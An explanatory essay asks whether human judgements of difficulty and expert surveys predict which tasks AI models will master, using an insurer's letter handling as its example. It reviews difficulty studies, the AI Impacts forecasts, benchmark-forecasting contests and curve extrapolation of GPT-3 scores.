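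Only some of the insurer's queues resemble common text. Millions of documents discuss complaints and changes of address, but few discuss queue 17B. That queue takes mid-term policy changes awaiting a reinsurer's consent, except those with a foreign address, which go to queue 22. A new clerk learns both kinds of queue in a week, whereas a general model may handle complaints from a one-line instruction and still need a page of rules or a set of examples for 17B.

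### Answers that are cheap to check

Reinforcement learning gives models an advantage on tasks where something can score their attempts cheaply, however hard people find those tasks.

Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right once in 100 attempts, so that a batch of 1,000 attempts contains about ten correct answers. If a short program can find those ten, training can make similar answers more likely, and checking costs almost nothing. If one of the insurer's clerks has to judge each attempt, at two minutes and $1 apiece, checking the batch takes 33 hours and costs $1,000, and a training run may need a great many batches.

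Competition mathematics is hard for nearly everyone, but a program can check the answers, so a model can be trained by reinforcing its correct attempts. Most adults can tell whether a letter to a bereaved customer strikes the right tone, but no program can judge this as certainly as it can check a mathematical answer. Ranking the two tasks by human difficulty would miss this large advantage for mathematics. The advantage disappears if the model never succeeds, because there are then no correct attempts to reinforce.

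### Comparisons between different tasks

Economists often ask volunteers to do small, tedious tasks to measure how much effort people will make. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and only an exact answer counted as correct.

| Task | What the solver has to do | Mean accuracy of the 23 models |
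|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Number pairs | Find the two numbers in a 4 × 4 grid that sum to 10 | 97.6% |
| Letter decoding | Turn seven digits into letters, using a key | 94.1% |
| Sequence completion | Give the next number in a pattern | 90.0% |
| Distorted text | Transcribe 12 distorted letters and digits | 77.4% |
| String entry | Copy nine special characters and spaces exactly | 37.0% |
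| Counting zeros | Count the zeros in a 15 × 10 table | 27.2% |
| Sudoku | Complete a 6 × 6 grid | 25.0% |

Belotti and colleagues point out that addition was the easiest task for the models, although economists have traditionally considered it demanding, and that counting zeros, which is less demanding for people, was among the hardest. String entry showed a similar reversal. People copy the symbols one at a time, but the models tended to alter or reformat them without warning. Sudoku matched human difficulty more closely, since people also find it hard.

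The study's design exaggerates some of these differences. The models received each task as an image, so a wrong count may reflect poor vision. They could produce at most 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, which may be too few to solve a Sudoku. The averages also combine old and new models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 85% of the zero counts right, and GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudokus. Belotti and colleagues did not measure how hard people find the tasks, so the comparison relies on economists' descriptions of human difficulty.

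### Comparisons within one task

Human judgement predicts machine difficulty better when it ranks items of the same kind. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and small text-editing jobs. They put the questions in 15 wordings. In most of these areas, they looked for a measurable feature that matched people's sense of difficulty, such as the number of letters in an anagram or the number of carries in a sum. They converted this feature to a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of average people expected to fail. The anagram "efe" (fee) scores 18, "ngiotuq" (quoting) scores 50, and a jumbled "acknowledgements" scores 97.

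Accuracy fell as human difficulty rose for every model, and the correlations were high except for one family of models on addition. But the models still got easy questions wrong, and no LLaMA model reached 60% even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues describe models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more but might fail on "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed on "3913 + 92 =". All of these models are several generations old, so their error rates on easy questions are weak evidence about current models. The study still shows that a measure of difficulty can rank questions correctly without identifying a range in which a model is reliable.

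More recent evidence comes from *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026), which presents puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of one Dutch word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a profession lead to "advocaat", which is a surname, the drink and the Dutch word for "lawyer". Three native speakers attempted each of the 200 test puzzles and were right 54% of the time on average. The figures below show the accuracy of a small open model, an OpenAI model from April 2025 and one from July 2026, grouped by how many of the three people solved each puzzle.

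| Model | No one solved it (43 puzzles) | One person (47) | Two people (53) | All three (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

In each row, accuracy rises with the number of people who found the answer, though the pattern is less regular among the weakest models. For the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the human results correctly predict which groups of puzzles are harder, but not how often the model fails. It solved 72.5% of the puzzles that none of the three people solved, although its error rate on those puzzles was about six times its rate on the ones everybody solved.

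van Noord and Voors inspected the 43 puzzles by hand and couldn't find a single cause for the model's success. Reasoning certainly helped. With reasoning switched off, the same model solved 46.5% of these puzzles, 26 points fewer, whereas on the puzzles that all three people solved the loss was only 8 points. The best of the human solvers also left 47 of her or his 79 unsolved puzzles blank, which suggests a failure to think of candidates more than a failure to judge them. Familiarity with the source may have helped too. The clues came from Dutch Wikipedia, and a simple keyword search over Wikipedia descriptions picked the right word 69% of the time from 2,087 candidates.

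The relationship was weaker in a much larger comparison. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compares how many students missed each question with how many models did. The correlation was 0.318 over 3,227 questions from the first examination and 0.333 over 3,244 from the second, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Squaring these figures suggests that the students' ranking accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the models' ranking. The correlations may be low partly because models that miss few questions show little variation between questions.

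In *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, expert ratings were a fairly good guide to which questions the models would get right. The task is to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry from their descriptions. Fifteen models were right between 14% and 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their own accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least feasible to about 80% on the most feasible. The models also did better on questions that the experts rated as more feasible and less difficult. The models' ratings of their own chances were a poor guide to their accuracy.

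These experts did more than glance at the questions. Sehwag and colleagues matched each expert to questions in their own subfield, and three-quarters of the experts had doctorates. Question format could also explain some of the ordering. The models generally did better on multiple-choice questions than on questions with numerical answers, and the experts may have considered multiple-choice questions more feasible. With that reservation, the result is good evidence that people who know a field can tell which of its questions have predictable answers.

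### What people infer from a few answers

In practice, few managers rate hundreds of items. They try a model on a handful of questions and infer the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this inference. They write a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where *x* is a question, *f* is the model and *t* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The term *h* is the share of all the questions people give the model that question *x* makes up, and it depends on what they believe the model can do. An ordinary benchmark fixes those shares in advance.

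Because *h* can change with the model, a more capable model can perform worse in use. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, and its users realise this. They give it 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Its users see it solve a multivariable problem, assume it can do anything easier, and give it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. It gets 200 out of 300 right, or 67%, although it can answer every question that A can.

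Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to see how people generalise. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. The revisions they did make were regular enough for a small language model to predict many of them from the text of the questions.

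The researchers then used the predicted beliefs to simulate which questions people would give to various models. When mistakes did little harm, larger models did better. When mistakes were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose for them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the same assumptions would be wrong less often about a newer model with fewer gaps. But the risk remains if someone at the insurer sees a model handle a difficult pension dispute and concludes that it doesn't need testing on changes of address.

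### When human ratings carry over

Human ratings may help within one kind of task and mislead across kinds, but this explanation fits some of the findings better than others. The anagrams, the sums and the Dutch puzzles support the first part, and the economists' tasks support the second. However, the medical questions all came from the same kind of examination, and students' results were only a modest guide to the models' results. The experts' ratings put the *SciPredict* questions in a useful order, even though the questions covered 33 subfields and three formats. "Kind of task" is also vague enough that anyone could redraw the boundaries to fit the results.

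Human difficulty ratings should carry over to models when the cause of the difficulty affects both people and models, but not when it affects only one of them. Longer anagrams, for example, have more possible arrangements for any solver. In the Dutch study, the answer's frequency in newspapers correlated with success for both models (0.45) and people (0.34). Neither people nor models can predict an experiment's result when it doesn't follow from the available information. Causes that affect only one group include tokenization for models and boredom for people.

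This also explains why the rule about kinds of task works as often as it does. Within one task, the format and the necessary steps mostly stay the same, so the remaining differences tend to affect people and models alike. Between two tasks, the format, the amount of relevant training text and the ease of checking can all change at once. The medical examination may be an exception because students often fail when they haven't memorised something, which is less of an obstacle for a model trained on a large share of the world's medical writing. None of the studies described here tested that explanation.

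The insurer can probably use clerks' opinions to rank letters by difficulty. Letters that clerks disagree about will probably be hard for a model too, because some of them have no clear right answer. Clerks' opinions are much less useful for judging whether sorting letters will be harder to automate than drafting replies, and they cannot supply the error rate for either task.

### Are such guesses noisy but unbiased?

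In the discussion below his post, Finnveden defended a limited use of human judgement. He suggested estimating whether a machine could do a job by dividing it into subtasks and asking whether each seems easier or harder than benchmark tasks that models have more or less solved. He accepted that people are bad at judging what is hard for a model, but he expected their errors to have no consistent direction. If a benchmark question and a question from the job are equally hard for a model, he reasoned, a person should be as likely to overrate the difficulty of the first as of the second.

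He specified that the benchmark results should come from a model that has seen only a few examples, because a model fine-tuned on thousands can learn shortcuts that work only on that benchmark. He also admitted that the method needs a sensible way to divide a job into subtasks, and that recognising which subtask comes next is itself a subtask.

Finnveden's critic, a researcher in natural language processing, objected earlier in the exchange that people judge a dataset's difficulty by how a human would solve it, though a machine need not solve it that way. The two also disagreed about how benchmarks compare with ordinary work. Finnveden thought that designers select difficult and ambiguous questions, so 90% on a benchmark would correspond to at least 99% in ordinary conversation. The critic replied that designers select questions that are convenient to use and likely to show progress. A human-level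 score may also mean little if the people who set the standard disagreed with each other. The critic argued that such a score is evidence that the people were unreliable rather than that the model is reliable.

The critic's objection does not by itself refute Finnveden, because the errors could still balance out if people misjudge benchmark questions and job questions in the same way. But neither set of questions is a random sample. Suppose ten benchmark tasks look equally hard, and models have solved the five that happen to suit them. A new task that looks just as hard resembles the five unsolved tasks as much as the five solved ones, so the chance that models can do it is closer to 50% than to 100%. Someone who compares it only with solved tasks will be too optimistic. When benchmarks are filtered for questions that models fail, those questions tend to be harder for models than ordinary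 questions that look equally hard to people. This biases estimates toward pessimism, but the two biases won't necessarily cancel.

Some errors also have a known direction. If clerks leave out the steps they do without effort, they leave them out for every letter and queue, so averaging more clerks' guesses won't correct the error.

Unbiased guesses about subtasks can still produce a biased guess about the whole. Suppose two teams at the insurer work in parallel on two parts of the system, and each part is equally likely to take 5 or 15 days, for an average of 10. The system is ready only when both parts are. Both take 5 days one time in four, and otherwise the insurer waits 15, so the average wait is 12.5 days. A guess of 10 days, though right on average for each part, is too low for the system, and the gap would grow with more parts.

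## How well experts have predicted which tasks would fall

A forecaster can be right about how quickly machines are taking on new tasks but wrong about which tasks come next. Suppose she lists ten office tasks and predicts that within two years machines will be able to do the five she thinks are easiest. If machines can then do five of the ten, but only two of the ones she named, she predicted the pace exactly but picked the tasks slightly worse than chance. The insurer needs to know which tasks come first, because it can't tell from the pace alone whether letter sorting will be among the five.

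The overall pace of progress can be easier to predict than the order in which tasks will be automated, because averages hide jumps on individual tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as they grew. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

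### Surveys of AI researchers

Most of the evidence about the order in which tasks would fall comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In 2016 its founder, Katja Grace, emailed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts asked recent authors at the same conferences almost identical questions between June and August 2022. About 740 replied, only 45 of whom had taken part in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which covered six publication venues and received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the people it reached.

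The surveys have 32 tasks in common, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and the 2023 survey added seven more. Respondents estimate when each task will be feasible, which in the 2023 wording means that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". They are told to ignore whether any lab would choose to. Their answers therefore estimate when the remaining effort will fall below a fixed threshold, and a task can count as feasible even if the resulting system costs more than the staff it replaces.

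In the 2023 survey, each respondent considered only four tasks, so nobody ranked the whole list. For each task, they gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement, so a published date depends partly on the analyst's choices.

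A related survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), collected forecasts from 296 researchers in 2019. It is less useful for tracking changes because it reworded many of the questions.

### How the first two panels did

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with events up to 2023. For each task, he uses respondents' median estimate of the year when it would have a 50% chance of being feasible. The table gives his figures for tasks that involve language or code.

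| Task | Median date, 2016 panel | Median date, 2022 panel | First achieved, in Alexander's grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer easily googled factoid questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Provide phone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent person who is not an expert | 2023 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
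| Write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer easily googled open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Transcribe speech in various accents as well as a human | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 in one table, not achieved in another |
| Read a passage aloud indistinguishably from a human | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
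| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 panel's predictions look impressive. By Alexander's count, six of the 32 tasks arrived earlier than the median date and six later, including those that were overdue when he wrote. Respondents had also given dates for a 10% and a 90% chance, and only one task fell outside that range. The exception was beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which respondents had been 90% sure AI would have done by then.

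The 2022 panel did much worse. Nine tasks on its list had been achieved by 2023, each before the panel's median forecast date. The panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being achieved so early.

Three of the nine had been achieved before the 2022 survey began. A program called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, yet the panel's median date for playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027. By 2021, systems had also learned to write simple Python algorithms and to group unfamiliar objects into classes, but the panel didn't expect either until 2025.

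Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a task that was already solved, but this doesn't explain all of their errors. Alexander tests the explanation with five other tasks, which ChatGPT first accomplished about three months after the survey closed. The panel's median forecasts for these were four, five, five, nine and ten years. The right answer was zero by the survey's definition of feasible, since a laboratory built the system in less than a year.

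Alexander's comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2022 panel. The panel's earliest median date for any task was 2024, so a grader working in 2023 could find tasks that had arrived early, nine in this case, but none that were late. The eight surprises are better evidence that the panel was too cautious, since only about three of the 32 tasks would have arrived that soon if each had a 10% chance of doing so. However, a single system accomplished five of the eight, which makes them closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

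### Deciding when a task has fallen

These scores also depend on how strictly someone reads the wording. Alexander calls his dating of the achievements subjective. Three judges agreed that Pluribus met the poker milestone, although it won in an experiment and never entered the tournament. The milestone that requires "good answers" to questions without a definite answer leaves more room for argument. Alexander's first table lists speech transcription and building a three-dimensional model from a video as achieved, but his second table lists both as not achieved.

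A task can also be feasible before anyone has achieved it. The Angry Birds task might have been feasible for years if no well-funded laboratory cared enough to spend a year on it. A grader would still mark the forecast wrong because nobody has done it.

Grades from 2023 give no evidence about the models of 2026. Someone grading the forecasts now would have the same difficulties with wording, and would also have difficulty interpreting evidence from real deployments. For example, the Commonwealth Bank had a voice bot answering customers' calls in 2025 and reversed its job cuts, but the reversal doesn't show whether any laboratory could build a bot that serves callers as well as the bank's staff did. The 2016 panel's record is also less complete than it looked in 2023, because 15 of its 32 median dates fell in 2026.

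### The order in which tasks fell

Alexander reports a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 panel expected tasks to fall and the order in which they did. The panel's clearest error was Angry Birds, which it expected to fall first but which had still not fallen when Alexander wrote.

The correlation is unreliable because so few tasks had been achieved. The nine tasks with achievement dates in Alexander's second table give a correlation of 0.13, which is within his range. That table dates the history essay to 2023, but the opening of his article dates it to 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Using 2022 instead doubles the correlation to 0.26.

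A standard calculation shows how little nine tasks can establish. To put a 95% interval around a correlation *r* from *n* independent pairs, a statistician first converts it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

then adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(n − 3), and converts the results back. With *r* = 0.13 and *n* = 9, the interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7. The panel could have had no skill at all, or a fair amount. Even this interval is too narrow, since the formula assumes that the tasks are independent, and five of them fell together.

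The panel's forecasts also barely ranked the tasks. Half of its 32 medians were 2027, five years after the survey, so they don't show whether respondents thought translation harder than phone banking. Similarly, 15 of the 32 medians from 2016 were exactly ten years away. People asked for a date apparently choose a round number of years, which is enough to convey "fairly soon" but hides any finer ranking they may have in mind.

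For the insurer, these surveys are weak evidence that letter sorting will become feasible to automate before some other task, or that experts can't predict which will come first. A direct test would be to have the same people rank a few dozen tasks without ties, then wait until most of the tasks had become feasible.

### Dates that move with the calendar

A forecasting habit may explain the contrast between the two panels. Alexander cites Platt's law, the observation that forecasters tend to place transformative AI about 30 years ahead whatever the current year is. People may treat smaller tasks similarly. If they always guess that a "hard but not impossible" task is about six years away, they will answer 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If the task is automated in 2023, the first group will look much more accurate than the second, though both used the same rule.

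Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median task's expected date moved three years later. This is halfway between no change, which would have happened if forecasters had learned nothing new and kept their original dates, and a six-year shift, which would have happened if they had always predicted the same number of years away.

Some of that movement was reasonable. The 2016 panel expected phone banking to be feasible in 2022, so a respondent in 2022 who believed it still wasn't had to name a later date. The missed date was also some evidence that the task was harder than people had thought. Neither reason applies to poker, whose expected date moved from 2019 to 2027 although a machine had succeeded in 2019.

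The habit weakened after ChatGPT. In the 2023 survey, the expected dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by one year on average, even though more than a year had passed since the previous survey. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. The experts had evidently noticed that the field was moving faster, but the average is weak evidence of whether they had become better at predicting which task would be automated next.

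### How wording moves the answer

Researchers' answers also depend on the wording of the question. AI Impacts asked some respondents to estimate when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others to estimate when machines could do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

| Year of survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
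|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from a survey that AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis covered 1,580 researchers. About 10% of the people invited replied. The sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts recruits. The answers were more than 18 months old when the survey was published.

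Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Respondents answered the occupation question after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have imagined physical work when they read "occupations", or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite an instruction to consider only feasibility. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

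A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half the respondents named the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of success (the fixed-probabilities framing), and the other half gave the chance of success by certain years (the fixed-years framing). For machines that can do every task, the forecast 50% chance was 17 years away with the first framing and 34 years away with the second. Fixed years had produced later dates in the earlier surveys too. Grace and colleagues don't know which framing is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

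The wording of a question affects forecasts even for narrow tasks. Alexander mentions a 2016 question about classifying images. Respondents answered 2020 when asked for the year AI would have a 50% chance of succeeding, but when asked for the chance of success by 2026, they also said 50%.

One way to handle the disagreement is to combine the answers. When Adamczewski pooled the 2023 responses about tasks and occupations, the median expert gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That wide range summarises opinion more fairly than either of the two central dates. An organisation can easily run a similar check on its own experts. The insurer could ask half of its experts when a machine will sort letters as accurately as the clerks, and the other half how likely this is by 2028. If the answers conflict, none of the dates deserves much weight.

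Averages also hide disagreement among people who answer the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30%.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

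The first contests to forecast benchmark scores produced large errors, even though a benchmark removes most of the argument about whether a machine has succeeded and forecasters can look up the current score. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged a contest with prizes for predicting scores in June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters expected about 13%, and the best model reached 50%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, they expected 57%, and the best score was about 68%.

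In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which participants forecast, among other things, AI benchmark scores for mid-2025. The AI experts gave a 21% probability to the result that occurred on MATH and 25% to the one on MMLU. The superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, gave 9% and 7%. Their general forecasting skill evidently did not prevent them from underestimating progress in AI.

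Forecasts for 2025 were better. A survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, asked people to predict benchmark scores and other indicators for the end of that year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast was about right on benchmarks overall, but about 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

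The overall result hides a large forecasting error on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. People who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was below the 24% o3 scored before the end of 2024. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* shows that those who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts. Some of the survey's later accuracy may therefore be due to people answering after the announcement.

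Another question concerned RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks on which AI systems compete with human experts. The best AI score at the end of 2024 was 0.61, and forecasters expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human result during 2025. An interim update, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts*, found that AI had passed the median human expert by May, so the forecast of rapid progress was at least correct in direction by then.

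The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel of experts who repeatedly answer questions about AI. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the panel's forecasts. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the public. The experts expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

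Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for detailed models of AI timelines, similarly concluded in 2026 that her own forecasts had underestimated progress in software engineering. Her 2020 model had put the median date for AI that could do everything as well as people at 2052. In 2022 she moved it up to 2040, partly because GPT models had impressed her more than she expected.

### Whether a named benchmark helps

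Forecasters probably do better on a benchmark with a visible trend than on a task described in a sentence, but these results don't establish it, because the surveys also differed in horizon and respondents. The AI Digest survey looked one year ahead, while the AI Impacts panels looked five or ten years ahead on many tasks, and most forecasts are easier over a shorter horizon. AI Digest's respondents chose to enter a forecasting exercise, and their median forecast for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The AI Impacts panels were published researchers, most of whom had no special experience of forecasting.

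Naming a specific benchmark does not guarantee an accurate forecast. The forecast for MATH missed by 37 points, even though the outcome was unambiguous and the horizon was only about a year. The benchmark was new and models had scored below 10%, so forecasters had almost no trend to extend. In 2025 they had more past results to go on, because many benchmarks had a history of rising scores.

The AI Digest survey offers a better comparison because the same people forecast several kinds of outcome over the same year. They predicted benchmark scores well, but were less accurate on revenue and public attention. This suggests that they were better at predicting how models would perform on tests than how people would respond to the models. Revenue is not a task, however, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have forecast a described task such as "provide phone banking as well as a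 human".

Forecasts are informative when the questions have clear answers. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site that scores its users and gives more weight to those with good records. The site's forecasts were more accurate than a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened before. They scored 0.88 points better than the rule on the 56 questions about AI and 1.25 points better on questions of all kinds. AI may be harder to forecast, or the site's users may have chosen harder questions about it.

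Even these forecasters' estimates swung widely when the question covered many abilities at once. Their predicted date for an AI that could pass a set of varied tests fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose again, and then dropped sharply around April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a larger model. Some users defended the last change by saying PaLM had confirmed a trend they already expected to continue.

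Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores also don't show that the same people can forecast broader tasks well. To compare the two skills fairly, a researcher would need the same forecasters to predict both a benchmark score and success on a described task from the same line of work, for the same date. For the insurer, that could mean forecasting a model's accuracy on a public set of business letters and on 1,000 of the insurer's own.

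## Predicting a task from benchmarks and smaller models

A forecaster can also fit a curve to the scores of existing models and extend it to models not yet trained. Developers do this because large training runs are too expensive to use as experiments. The insurer could do the same with its letters. If three successive generations of a model sorted 60%, 70% and 78% of them correctly, the error rate fell by about a quarter each time, and at that rate the next generation might sort about 84% correctly.

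Extrapolation of this kind has worked fairly well for averages over many tests and much less well for single tasks.

### Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave benchmark scores for eight models, the largest being GPT-3 itself. Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used these scores to estimate how much further developers would have to scale such models for them to answer nearly all the benchmark questions correctly.

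Finnveden began by putting all the benchmarks on one scale, since 50% is a poor score when there are two possible answers and a good one when there are a thousand. The formula is

rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (maximum − chance).

Chance is the score from guessing at random or always giving the most common answer. On a four-choice test with a maximum of 95%, an accuracy of 60% becomes (60 − 25) / (95 − 25) = 0.5, halfway from chance to the maximum. The maximum is partly a guess. Where a human score existed, Finnveden assumed the maximum was about five points higher. He then averaged over 11 task categories instead of individual benchmarks, because arithmetic alone had ten benchmarks and its late surge would otherwise have made overall progress appear to accelerate.

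The next step relates the scores to next-token loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 11% gives a loss of −ln(0.11), or about 2.2, which was roughly the average loss of the model in the series closest in size to GPT-2. Finnveden used loss instead of model size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. That was far more text than the small models could use efficiently, so they were unusually good for their size, and a trend based on size would have understated the benefit of scaling. Using loss requires assuming that models with the same loss do equally well on downstream tasks, however they reached that loss.

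Finnveden then fitted curves. In most categories the scores rose in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of the loss. A straight line can't continue past 100%, so he also fitted S-curves of the form

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *t*))),

where *s* is the rescaled score, *x* increases as the loss falls, *k* sets the steepness and *t* is the turning point, at which the score reaches 50% and stops accelerating. He preferred the S-curves as a central guess but thought they were more likely to be too low than too high. Arithmetic, unscrambling letters and the adversarial test ANLI clearly didn't follow straight lines, so he fitted no lines to them, and he left ANLI out of the S-curves as well.

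Finally, a scaling law converts a future model's size and training data into a loss, from which the fitted curve gives a score. Finnveden first used a law that OpenAI published in 2020. In 2023 he switched to the one from the Chinchilla team:

reducible loss = 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28.

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The reducible loss is the part of the loss above a floor that no model can go below, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The estimated reducible loss is about 0.31 for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and about 0.23 for Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so PaLM needed eight times as much compute as GPT-3 to lower the reducible loss by a quarter.

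In 2020 Finnveden concluded that reaching near-maximum scores would take at least a thousand times more compute, at a cost of around $1 billion. He thought it more likely than not that models would reach those scores with 100,000 to a million times more. That would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices and with 2020 methods, but he expected better software and cheaper hardware to cut this to perhaps $1–10 billion within five to ten years.

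### How the forecast held up

In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (April 2022), Finnveden checked his earlier extrapolation by adding PaLM to its graph. PaLM was above the trend on SuperGLUE, a standard suite of language tests, and on the trend for common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. It was below the trend on finishing passages, Winograd-style pronoun problems and answering factual questions. The average over all categories was almost exactly on the trend.

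He added two more models in 2023. Google's PaLM 2 showed much the same pattern as PaLM. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the original exercise. GPT-4 beat the curve on grade-school science questions, fell below it on pronouns and on a reading test that involves arithmetic, and matched it on a test about everyday events. Its average across the four also matched the curve.

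These results support the method, though less than the averages suggest. Google hadn't reported PaLM's loss on a comparable text, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and data. He also relied on a press leak for PaLM 2's size and an outside estimate for GPT-4's compute. He weighted the categories arbitrarily, as he pointed out. He noted too that developers had improved their methods since GPT-3, which should have put PaLM above a trend based on GPT-3. PaLM was somewhat disappointing by that standard. Several benchmarks were also nearly solved, which left little room for a forecast to be badly wrong.

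### Scores near chance

Finnveden warned that you can't tell from noisy scores where an S-curve will turn unless many of them lie beyond the turn. Suppose six models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, will take a four-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Only the first three exist so far. The table shows three S-curves that the scores might follow.

| Curve | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
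|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at model 5 | 25.2% | 25.8% | 28.6% | 38.7% | 62.5% | 86.3% |
| Turns at model 8 | 25.6% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 29.3% | 33.2% | 39.8% |
| Levels off at 36% | 25.3% | 25.9% | 27.6% | 30.6% | 33.6% | 35.3% |

For the first three models, the curves differ by at most 1.4 points. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone shifts a score by about that much, so the forecaster can't tell which curve is right. Yet the first curve predicts 86% for model 6 and the third predicts 35%. The turning points of the first two curves are a factor of 1,000 apart in compute. Model 4's score would confirm or rule out the first curve, but the second and third stay within 1.3 points of each other until model 6, even though one of them eventually reaches 100%.

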